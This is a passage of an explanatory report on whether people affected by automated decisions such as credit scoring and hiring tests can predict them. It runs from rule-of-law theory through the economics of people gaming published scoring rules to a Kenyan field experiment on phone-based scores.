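# Whether people can predict how AI decision systems will treat them: credit scores, content moderation, state risk profiles and the problem of gaming

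## What it means for a decision to be predictable to the person it affects

Banks, employers, online platforms and public authorities use automated systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, who gets an interview, whose post stays online and whose benefit claim needs further review. Some of these systems apply rules written by people. Many others are statistical models that score new cases using patterns found in records of past ones. The people affected usually have no part in building, buying or running these systems. Legal thinkers have long held that people should be able to find out beforehand what the state will punish, so that they can avoid it. It is much less settled whether a credit score or a hiring test should, or could, meet a similar standard.

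In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him without explanation. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, but his behaviour at work had drawn no complaints since.

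To avoid those refusals Behm would have needed four things, and the same four conditions hold for anyone who wants to protect themselves against a system of this kind:

1. The person knows the rule in advance. Behm did not know which answers counted against an applicant, or how heavily.
2. The person can see their own record. Behm learned his grade only because a friend passed it on.
3. The person can change the behaviour that counts. An applicant can learn to work a till, but nobody can decide to stop having bipolar disorder, if that is what the test picked up.
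4. The rule stays stable long enough to act on. Good advice about one test is worth little if the employer replaces it before the next application.

In this report, an affected person is someone, like Behm, about whom a system decides and who did not build, buy or run it. The decision-maker is the company or authority that uses the system to decide, in this case the employer. The test answers are a proxy, a measurable feature that the employer uses in place of what it wants to know, presumably whether the applicant will do the job well. An applicant who memorises the high-scoring answers without becoming a better worker is gaming the test. An applicant who scores higher because they have become a better worker has made an improvement. Predictability is the affected person's ability to know beforehand which behaviour will lead to which outcome.

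Predictability is different from explanation, which usually comes after the decision. In Washington, D.C., teachers lost their jobs partly because of scores from a proprietary model called IMPACT, and they could find nobody to explain the scores to them. An explanation would have helped them challenge the dismissals, but it would have come too late to help them avoid a low score. Vredenburgh calls these two uses of information backward-looking accountability and forward-looking agency. Information provided for one can also help with the other. She notes that British judges have justified making officials state their reasons both as guidance to other people on likely future decisions and as a way for the person concerned to see whether there are grounds for an appeal. But the reason for a refusal helps with the next attempt only if the rule is still in force and the reason concerns something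 the person can change.

Contestability, the power to challenge a decision, is also distinct from predictability. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission without ever having seen the rule. A predictable decision can also be inaccurate. Australia's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. Anyone who knew the formula could have worked out whether a debt notice was coming, but the formula was wrong for people with seasonal or irregular work because it credited them with income in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. According to Vredenburgh, people could correct mistaken notices once public campaigns had spread word of the method. Conversely, a model can forecast very well without giving anyone any idea of what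 to do.

### The standard that law sets for its own rules

The best-known statement of the legal standard is in *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller told the story of an inept king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, and drew a requirement from each failure. Laws must be general, public, prospective (no punishing people under rules made later), clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. Fuller thought these requirements were a matter of morality as well as good craftsmanship. He wrote that judging people by unpublished or retroactive laws shows "indifference" to their "powers of self-determination".

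Three of the four conditions, publicity, possibility and stability, have clear precedents on Fuller's list. The second, sight of one's own record, does not, apparently because it could be taken for granted in law. A driver can know whether she parked on the pavement. But a loan decision depends on a file that other people compile, which the applicant may never have read and which may contain mistakes, so she needs more than Fuller's list includes.

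Other theorists value predictability mainly because it lets people plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that fixed and published rules make it "possible to foresee with fair certainty" how the authorities will use their coercive powers, so people can plan their affairs around them. In later work he compared a known law to a law of nature, which a person can use for her own purposes, as she might use the fact that water boils. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz agreed in 1977 that predictable law treats people as "capable of planning and plotting their future". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) recounts, he also compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, a virtue in the tool that serves good and bad purposes alike. A predictable rule can therefore still be unjust, as it would be if a lender openly refused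 everyone from one part of town.

In the United States, courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness because the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles people to fair notice of what the law forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court barred Oklahoma from enforcing a statute that made public contractors pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality" or face criminal penalties. A builder could not tell which rate that was or how far the locality extended. Later rulings also stressed the danger of arbitrary enforcement. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance because its wording gave people no fair notice and left the police free to arrest almost anyone they chose. American judges apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal law and less strictly to business regulation.

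In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights set out its own test for how predictable a law must be. English courts had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, because publication would be contempt of court while claims against the manufacturer were pending. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction is "prescribed by law". The court held that people must therefore have adequate access to the law and be able to foresee the consequences of an action to a reasonable degree, with professional advice if necessary, though not with absolute certainty. It found that the English law of contempt met this test, even though it was old, judge-made and disputed. The newspaper still won, because the court found that the restriction was not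 necessary in a democratic society.

So the law requires less predictability than Hayek's language suggests. It tolerates some vagueness, as long as a competent adviser can work out the likely answer from written material available to them.

### Why a learned model does not fit

A legal rule has the form "if you do A, B will follow", and it exists before the conduct that officials judge by it. A learned model contains no such statement. Suppose a lender has facts about an applicant, such as income, past late payments and the age of their accounts. A model built from old loans estimates the probability that someone with those facts will fail to repay, and the lender approves the loan if that probability is below a chosen cut-off. In a simple model, each fact adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, which the lender could publish as a sort of rule. In a more complex model, the effect of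 any single fact depends on all the others, so closing an old account might help one applicant and hurt another, and no short piece of advice is true for everybody.

The criteria are also correlations, which can contradict common sense. *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024) discusses a statistical tool that Idaho used to set care budgets for disabled adults. Litigation revealed that the tool lowered a person's budget by $8,095 for an entry of "other neurological impairment(s)", by $5,715 for needing help with feeding, and by $4,201 for needing total support with laundry. The likely cause was that several inputs rose and fell together. A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of such inputs, and it may give one of them a weight with the wrong sign. A claimant who sensibly made sure that the assessor noted every need could have received a smaller budget as a result.

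Retraining also makes decisions harder to predict. A legislature that wants to change a law has to pass and publish a new one. A company can refit its model on newer data or move the cut-off without telling applicants, who will notice only that a strategy that used to work has stopped working. The seventh failure of Fuller's King Rex was to change his rules so often that his subjects could not use them to guide their actions, but even he had to announce the changes.

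*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2023) distinguishes complying with a rule, which means letting it guide the decision, from merely conforming to it, which means reaching matching results by some other route. The paper draws this distinction in response to the law professor Eugene Volokh, who has argued that the inner workings of automated judges do not matter if their written opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers. The distinction matters to the person affected because, if an official follows a rule, that person can apply the same rule to a new situation and expect the same answer. If a system has only matched the rule in every case so far, the person has less reason to be confident about how it will decide an unusual one.

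None of this is inherent to automation. Robodebt's averaging formula was short and simple, and a model that its owner leaves unchanged will normally give the same answer to the same inputs, which makes it more consistent than most offices.

### The case for extending the standard

Vredenburgh offers the most developed argument that decision-makers owe people something like known rules. She borrows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right is a limit on somebody's discretion, justified when it protects a weighty and widespread interest, when nothing else would protect that interest as well, and when the burden is tolerable. She applies this to an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to put their interests to those in charge, hold them to account for mistakes, and fit their own conduct to the rules. This interest becomes weighty in hierarchical institutions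 that people cannot realistically avoid. These include private firms as well as the state, since someone who needs credit to study, for example, can hardly avoid dealing with lenders.

A full explanation of a complex model would be useless to most people, a simple one may be false, and a personal one for every applicant would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules, together with free expert advisers who would help people as caseworkers do in a welfare office. Where even that cannot be done truthfully, she thinks what is acceptable depends on the stakes. Decision-makers should not use a system that imposes serious harms, or withholds things to which people are entitled, if those people have no chance to learn how to conform to its rules. If the system distributes benefits, a more abstract description may be enough, provided that it leaves competitors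 on an equal footing.

For forward-looking purposes, Vredenburgh wants people to receive causal knowledge about outcomes, such as what generally makes borrowers repay, alongside the relevant rules. She argues that this also limits gaming, since it directs people towards the real causes and away from the proxies. This part of the proposal is open to doubt, because a model may not take those causes into account. A borrower who builds up savings for a year has probably become a safer borrower, but her score will not change if the lender's data do not include savings. Causal knowledge helps people protect themselves only to the extent that the proxies follow the causes, and the people affected cannot check whether they do.

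Lazar (2024) explains in *Governing the Algorithmic City* why predictability is unlikely to arise by itself. He argues that publicity is an "accidental virtue" of law. Legislators publish laws because law relies on most people complying voluntarily, and people cannot comply with laws they have never heard of. A platform can delete posts or block actions whether or not its users know the rule, so it can do without publicity. Lazar draws a comparison with insurance, which made the lucky subsidise the unlucky for as long as nobody could tell them apart. Better prediction removes that fairness, and a society that wants to keep it has to engineer it deliberately and pay for it. In a companion paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that governing power must still be open to public knowledge and challenge, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

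Lazar's argument is about systems that stand between people, such as social networks, search engines and marketplaces. He explicitly excludes tools that only inform someone's decision, such as the risk scores that judges consult. His argument therefore applies directly to content moderation. It seems to extend fairly easily to credit scoring, because a lender's model also works whether or not applicants understand it.

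### Objections

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that a right to an explanation would in most cases be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way to get the goods people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. Their argument is strong when the aim is to catch errors, since an auditor with access to thousands of cases will find a biased pattern sooner than any one applicant could. It is weaker when the aim is to help people plan, because an audit can establish that a lender's model is sound and still leave an applicant with no idea what to do before she applies.

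A more familiar reply is that human officials are unpredictable too, which is true. Tasioulas draws on the work of Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on "noise", their word for unwanted variation in judgments. Some judges are consistently harsher than others, and the same judge may rule differently after his football team has lost. Fuller listed "bribery, prejudice, indifference, stupidity" among the things that lead officials to depart from the published law. If treating like cases alike were all that mattered, a model might often do better than a human official.

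People can, however, ask a human official questions before a decision, which they cannot do with a score. When Indiana automated its checks on welfare eligibility, claimants began to receive denials for "failure to cooperate", and a state senator, Vi Simpson, complained that they used to be able to phone a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing. Human errors also vary from one decision-maker to another, so an applicant who meets one prejudiced manager can try another shop, whereas a test that many employers buy repeats its mistake at all of them. Human decision-makers therefore set a low standard for consistency but a rather higher one for access.

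In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2011) doubts that predictability is the core of the rule of law. When people in Pakistan or the detainees at Guantanamo Bay demanded the rule of law, they were asking for independent judges and fair hearings. Waldron adds a second list to Fuller's: an impartial tribunal, legal representation, the right to confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments made, and an appeal. He admits that the two lists conflict, because lawyers who may argue about what the law means will sometimes change its accepted meaning and so make it less certain. He thinks we should acknowledge that the rule of law includes these conflicting demands.

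This is a good reason not to treat foreknowledge as sufficient, but it hardly justifies dispensing with it. Waldron does not argue that it does, and he grants that it is very hard to make a case at a hearing if the governing norms are secret or hopelessly vague. Hearings also take time and money, while an automated system may make thousands of small decisions a day, few of which anyone will ever contest. For most affected people, what they can know beforehand may be the only protection they get.

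Fixed rules can be unfair too, so insisting on predictability above all else may lead to more unfair decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, with a standard, such as the duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Standards leave room for circumstances that nobody foresaw. Smuha gives the example of Belgian migration law, which lets people apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances" and deliberately does not list them. Indiana's system, by contrast, treated any departure from the application procedure, even a missed phone call, as a refusal to cooperate, and denied the claim.

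But drivers have a fair idea of what a standard like "reasonable" means because they share the word, and much of the experience behind it, with the judge. According to Waldron, law that uses standards relies on ordinary people's thinking. A learned model's weights don't draw on this shared understanding, so the affected person has neither the certainty of a rule nor the common sense behind a standard to help them predict the decision.

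The last objection is that Hayek's demand concerned coercion by the state, while a private bank that declines a loan punishes nobody. The bank is choosing how to use its own money, and the applicant can try another one. The strength of this objection depends on whether the applicant has a real alternative. Vredenburgh imagines a society in which lenders must use several different scoring models, and she thinks people there would have a weaker claim to a detailed account of any one of them. Where most lenders consult the same score, a refusal from one is a fairly good sign that the rest will refuse too, so the freedom to go elsewhere helps the applicant much less.

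Competition aside, a lender differs from a legislature, which would be glad if everyone learned the law and obeyed it. A lender uses its model to tell good risks from bad ones, and it might no longer be able to if every applicant learned the model's proxies and matched them.

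## When publishing a rule leads people to game it

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count the books at home when it chooses its pupils. If parents find out, some will buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this example to introduce a mathematical model of gaming on which most later work builds. The example illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

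### The standard model

The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker goes first and publishes a classifier, which is a rule that sorts people into approved and refused. Each person then sees the rule and decides whether to change their features. Someone who starts with features $x$ chooses

$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \left[ f(x') - c(x, x') \right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, with $f(x') = 1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. $x'$ stands for any features the person could present instead, $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$, and "arg max" picks the $x'$ that makes the bracket largest. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so a person facing refusal makes the lowest-cost change that would win approval if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

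The decision-maker knows the costs, can work out these responses beforehand, and chooses $f$ to maximise

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[ h(x) = f(\Delta_f(x)) \right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of features in the population and $h(x)$ is the correct decision about a person with original features $x$. The expression is the share of people whom the rule classifies correctly after they have reacted to it. Because $h$ depends on the original features, nothing people do in response can make them more deserving. The model treats every change as gaming by assumption.

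Suppose a lender scores applicants out of 100, and those at 60 or above would repay while the rest would not. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant and each extra point costs 1, so applicants will buy up to ten points if that gets them approved. If nobody knows the rule, the lender can set a cutoff of 60 and approve only those who would repay. If the lender publishes that cutoff, everyone who starts at 50 or above will pass. A lender who foresees this can raise the cutoff to 70. Only applicants who start at 60 or above will then reach it, so the lender again approves the right people, but those who start between 60 and 69 have to pay for an approval they already deserved.

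The table shows what happens at four different bars if there is one applicant at each whole-number score from 40 to 99.

| Published bar | Bad risks approved | Good risks refused | Points that good risks need to buy, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 120 |

Raising the bar does not reduce the amount of gaming. In every row, the ten applicants just below the bar buy a total of 55 points. These applicants are all bad risks when the bar is 60 and all good risks when it is 70.

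Hardt and colleagues proved that such a shifted cut-off is the best the decision-maker can do for a class of costs they call separable, $c(x, x') = \max\{0,\, c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$. Roughly, each set of features has a value, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the difference between their values. Even with many features, the decision-maker then needs only to rank combinations by value and find the right cut-off. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with assumed costs based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review, such as by removing a malicious link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

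Much depends on the assumption about costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that under separable costs, moving between any two sets of features must be free in at least one direction, which seems unrealistic. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues showed that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A real lender would also have to find out what the costs are. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) assumes the lender doesn't know them and has it learn from a sequence of people's responses. These results don't show how much people actually change when they learn a rule, but researchers have measured that in a field experiment in Kenya.

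### Who pays for the higher bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, gave a name to the last column of the table. The social burden of a classifier is the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to pay to get it:

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{x' :\, f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\middle|\; y = 1 \right]$$

The minimum is the price of the cheapest approved features, $y = 1$ means the person deserves approval, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over these people. The burden counts the full price even for those who would give up. Averaged over the example's 40 good risks, it is 0 at a bar of 60, about 1.4 at 70 and 3 at 75.

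Milli and colleagues' main theorem is that any rule more accurate than the naive one, which ignores gaming, also imposes a higher burden. The theorem assumes that looking worse costs nothing and that looking better always costs more the further one goes. Under those conditions, the sensible choices lie between the naive bar and the most accurate one, here between 60 and 70. Beyond 70, the lender and the good applicants both lose. Milli and colleagues think the right choice will often be somewhere in between. For example, an aid organisation after a disaster shouldn't make people in need go to great expense to prove it, but its stock is too limited to give much of it to people who are gaming the criteria.

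The burden is also unequal. If each point costs one group 2 instead of 1, its members can afford only five points, and at a bar of 70 those who start between 60 and 64 will give up even though they would have repaid. Milli and colleagues proved that when two groups have equally good features but one pays more for each change, the gap between their burdens never shrinks as the bar rises. The gap also usually grows when everyone pays the same price but the deserving members of one group start with lower scores. They found this in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. But they assumed a fixed cost per point and did not measure what borrowers spend, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

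Publishing a rule causes only part of this burden. A lender that expects its secret rule to leak has the same reason to set a stricter standard, and creditworthy Americans already open credit lines just to improve scores whose formulas are proprietary.

### When the change is a real improvement

The result is very different if each point an applicant gains also makes them one point safer as a borrower. If the lender publishes the bar at 60, the applicants between 50 and 59 again work to raise their scores by a combined 55 points. This time the work makes them borrowers who will repay, so the lender is right to approve them and has no reason to move the bar. The effort was wasted in the first version, but here it produces ten more good loans, and applicants would not have made it if the lender had kept the rule secret.

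Most real features lie somewhere between these extremes, because people can raise them in more than one way. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a rule can steer people towards the ways that count as improvement. In their model a person divides a limited budget of effort among several actions, and the decision-maker sees only the resulting features:

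$$F_i = f_i\left( \sum_j \alpha_{ji} x_j \right)$$

$F_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $x_j$ is the effort put into action $j$, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is how strongly action $j$ raises feature $i$. The function $f_i$ converts effort into a feature value, usually with diminishing returns; $f$ no longer denotes a classifier.

Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and homework. A student can study, which improves both scores, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers online. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 to the test, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating on it raises the grade more than studying does. If both count equally, studying raises the average by 2 marks and either kind of cheating raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. But if studying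 added only 1 mark to each score, no weighting would make it the best choice, because splitting the hour between the two kinds of cheating would add 1.5 marks to each.

In general, a decision-maker can induce the effort it wants if and only if people cannot get better features by shifting that effort into other actions. When this condition holds, a weighted sum of the features is enough. This is encouraging for predictability because a weighted sum is among the easiest rules to publish and explain.

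A rule can also encourage behaviour that nobody wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argued that a child welfare risk tool could discourage families from using food stamps or public housing, because the tool counted past use of public services. Families who avoided these services would not be gaming the tool, and knowing the rule would leave them worse off.

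The model assumes that people know the rule and how their effort affects its outcome, and that the decision-maker knows this too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the assumption about people by allowing them to misunderstand the classifier or the causal links between features. Repeated decisions may also help. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) reports that Harris and colleagues found that a decision-maker could encourage a wider range of good behaviour when decisions are repeated and real improvements carry over to the next round but gaming does not. This only works if the rule keeps rewarding the same improvements.

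### Why secrecy can backfire

Hardt and colleagues doubted that hiding a rule would stop people from gaming it, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how a system works over everyone else.

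Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) showed in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that secrecy can also make the decision-maker's own results worse. Suppose the lender that moved its bar to 70 now hides it, and applicants share what they know and conclude that it is 69. A creditworthy applicant at 60 raises her score by nine points to 69 and is refused. An applicant who starts at 69 thinks she is safe, does nothing and is also refused, as is everyone between them. The lender loses ten good customers because the applicants' guess was one point too low. If they had guessed 80 instead, nobody between 60 and 69 would have thought it worth trying, and the lender would have lost the same ten.

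Ghalme and colleagues call the damage the price of opacity:

$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

The first term is the share of people whom the rule $f$ misjudges when they respond to their guess $\hat{f}$, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to $f$. A positive difference means that openness would have been more accurate. In this example, the guess and the real rule initially disagree only about the applicant at 69, but the guess changes the final outcome for all ten. The people whose final outcome changes because of the guess form what the paper calls the enlargement set. This set can be large even when the guess is very good, because people who change their features tend to stop right at where they think the boundary is. The definitions imply that secrecy reduces accuracy whenever this set contains more than twice as many people as the open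 rule would misjudge.

In experiments with synthetic data and a large set of loan requests, secrecy sometimes did a lot of harm, especially to users with few social connections, who had less information to guess the rule from. Bechavod and colleagues likewise found that groups can have unequal outcomes because some see fewer examples of past decisions than others, according to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024).

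The result depends on the lender raising its bar because it expects people to game a rule they know, while also keeping them from knowing the rule. A lender that left its bar at 60 and kept applicants completely ignorant of it would do better than any open lender in the table, with no mistakes and no burden on anyone creditworthy. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative. Their argument is therefore strongest where people are bound to learn something about the rule but not exactly what it is, which seems a fair description of credit scoring.

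Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker that keeps updating its rule as people arrive one by one. People cannot see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, much as university applicants may know last year's cut-off. They respond to a weighted average of these earlier rules, in which the latest has weight 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the longer people keep adapting to rules that no longer apply. Hiding the current rule instead of revealing it can multiply the number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or by $k_{\text{in}}$, the largest number of different starting points from which people can arrive at the same features. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

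These are worst-case figures for the least favourable sequence of applicants and for decision-makers that do not randomise, and they assume that some fixed rule would have classified everyone correctly. Shao and colleagues also found that the factor $k_{\text{in}}$ can appear even under a fully revealed rule, if people with no chance of approval change their features anyway, so secrecy does not cause all of the damage. The paper gives a good reason to doubt that hiding a changing rule is safe, but it does not estimate what a particular lender would lose.

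### Revealing part of a rule

Disclosure can also be partial. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld let the decision-maker announce a set of possible rules and privately choose which one to use. The true rule must be in the set, and a regulator limits how large or varied the set may be. In one of their examples, an employer says the coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Candidates who are good at both should do well either way, while the others have to prepare for both or risk being tested on something they haven't prepared for.

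Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people change their features only if the change guarantees approval under every rule in the set. Suppose the lender announces that its bar is somewhere between 60 and 70, and secretly uses 60. Applicants between 50 and 59 would need to reach 70 to be sure of approval, which is too much effort, so they don't try and the lender correctly refuses them. Those between 60 and 69 raise their scores to 70, although they would have passed anyway. The outcome is the same as if the lender had announced a bar of exactly 70, which fits Hikri and Rosenfeld's finding that ambiguity about the cut-off alone has only a limited effect. Ambiguity about how much each feature counts can have a larger effect, in some cases making the system more accurate than it would be if nobody could change their features.

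Making a given rule more ambiguous can only raise the burden on deserving people. But a decision-maker who is allowed to be vaguer may also choose a different rule, which can lower that burden. The paper concludes that some ambiguity, but less than the maximum, is usually best.

Real applicants may well not be so cautious. One who starts at 55 and gambles that the bar is 60 needs only five more points, and the lender will then wrongly approve him. The experiments used simulated behaviour, so they can't show how common such applicants are. For the person affected, this vagueness also differs from that of a legal standard such as "reasonable", because the lender's range is meant to make people prepare for a rule the lender does not intend to use.

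### When the gaming objection should count

Legal scholars have asked when the law should accept the risk of gaming as a reason for secrecy. In *The Algorithm Game* (2019), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky set out the concern formally but warned against overrating it. They think the right question is whether a proxy that seems better than other ways of deciding would still be better once people game it. In the lending example, the published cutoff score of 60 misjudges ten of the 60 applicants. If loan officers working without a score would misjudge fifteen, the lender should use the score despite the gaming.

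Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, object that this account does not examine when disclosure will actually lead to harmful gaming. They argue that it cannot do so to any serious extent unless four prerequisites hold:

1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change enough to improve their chances.
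3. Changing them is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving or giving a truer picture of them.

Under the last prerequisite, neither improvement nor what Cofone and Strandburg call strategic error correction counts as gaming. A qualified woman who removes signs of her gender from her CV, because the screening system wrongly marks women down, has changed a proxy without becoming a better candidate. But she already deserved the interview, so she is not gaming the system.

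The lending example meets all four prerequisites, but many real disclosures do not. New York City, for instance, has kept details of its school admissions lottery from parents partly because it feared they would game it, although the process relies heavily on random numbers that no parent can change.

This test is harder to use for promoting predictability because the second prerequisite for gaming is nearly the same as the third condition for self-protection, that people can change the behaviour that counts. A lender can safely publish the weight it gives to factors applicants cannot change, but applicants cannot act on that information. They would benefit most from disclosures about factors they can change, and whether those are safe to publish depends on the fourth prerequisite.

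Cofone and Strandburg also argue that accurate proxies are rarely easy to game. A charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service could require five years of volunteering at ten hours a week. Few people would fake devotion this way, because hardly anyone without it would put in the time. A requirement of ten hours in total would be easy to meet, but it would also be a poor sign of devotion. They allow for exceptions where the link between the proxy and the trait is accidental, as when police identify gang members by a hideout that the gang can abandon.

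This is plausible for many tests, but a decision-maker normally measures a rule's accuracy while people do not know the rule. The lender's bar of 60 was perfect until the lender published it. So a low error rate in past data is weak evidence that a rule will stay accurate once it is published, unless there is also reason to think the feature is hard to fake.

### Who benefits from secrecy

The 2026 article's main argument is about the decision-maker's motives. Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests and is hard to supervise. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and decision-makers as its agents. They include private lenders and employers because the law gives these firms duties to the public, such as not discriminating. Such an agent may buy a cheap, poor system, or focus on reducing the errors it will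 be blamed for. It can then say that disclosure would lead to gaming, when it actually fears that people will see how bad the system is.

They propose using a system's pattern of errors to test whether more should be disclosed. A decision-maker would routinely publish how often it wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people, for the population and for each major group, along with how its decisions are distributed among the groups. Publishing these figures would not help anyone game the system. Figures for each group are needed because an overall error rate can hide differences between them. In their example, a system with a 10% error rate overall is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. Marked differences between groups, or an unexplained excess of one kind of error, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker could rebut by justifying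 the pattern. If a system already wrongly approves many people, it is suspicious for its owner to cite gaming as a reason for secrecy, since gaming would only add more errors of a kind the owner already tolerates.

The main weakness of this approach is that errors are hard to measure. A lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the errors that matter most to affected people are the hardest to count. Cofone and Strandburg reply that decision-makers can use approximate methods, that they can see the distribution of outcomes even without knowing the errors, and that an owner who cannot produce any error rates for an important system has already failed a minimum standard. Their reply seems right as a reason to investigate a system, but it is a weaker basis for deciding which systems may stay secret, because a lender could look accurate simply by never learning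 about its wrongful refusals.

Decision-makers also invoke trade secrecy, arguing that firms will not invest in better systems if competitors can copy them. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument most readily for accurate commercial systems. It is weak when an authority builds its own system or commissions one under a contract that already pays for the development. The usual limits on trade secrets also work poorly here. Competitors can reverse-engineer a machine they buy, but they cannot buy a lender's decisions and may have no access to the data behind them. Patents, copyright or being first to market may protect the investment well enough without secrecy. There is also little reason to protect an inaccurate system, which probably took little investment and which competitors might improve.

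To address both objections, Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences. The public would get error rates, data sources and a general description of the system's aims and methods. Independent auditors or an expert agency could examine the code and the full model, and a court could order disclosure only to one side's lawyers and experts. If the first disclosures suggested problems, more would follow. Each intermediary creates its own principal-agent problem, so it matters, for example, who pays the auditors.

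This arrangement is better at holding decision-makers to account than at helping people plan, because only auditors receive the details that people could act on, and they must keep them confidential. The paper suggests that unions or public interest organisations could also see protected information as trusted representatives. A union could then check that a hiring test treats its members fairly, but it could not tell them how to pass.

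## A field experiment in Kenya on revealing a scoring rule

The models of gaming described so far rely on assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their behaviour. A lender deciding whether to publish its rule would want to know how much people actually change when they see it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Drafts had circulated since 2018, and the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026.

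Kenya suits such a test because lenders there often score people on how they use their phones. A digital credit app runs in the background, recording calls, texts and movements, and feeds the data to a model that estimates whether the owner will repay. By one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind outstanding in 2018. Some borrowers already try to figure out the rules. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out one lender's criteria, and then taken $30,000 in a day.

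### How the experiment worked

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants cash instead. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. At first a challenge paid between 50 and 250 Kenyan shillings (about $0.50 to $2.50). In October 2019 the researchers raised the maximum to 1,000 shillings (about $10).

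In some weeks the payment did not depend on what participants did, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks it depended on a single behaviour, so that participants might earn, for example, 12 shillings for every incoming call. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random to measure how strongly money affected each behaviour.

When people were paid one cent per text sent, they sent about 25 extra texts a week, although that estimate is very imprecise. One cent per person called during working hours led them to call only half an extra person on average. In general, people found it easier to change what they sent than what they received, and easier to change texts than calls. By the paper's estimates, receiving an extra call is about 30 times as hard as sending an extra text. People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th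 percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The last stage, from November 2019 to January 2020, imitated a credit score. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them, based on their phone use, as having a particular trait, such as high income. Other traits included intelligence, marital status and technical skill. The researchers randomly assigned each person either an ordinary scoring rule or one designed to withstand gaming, and separately randomized whether that person saw the rule.

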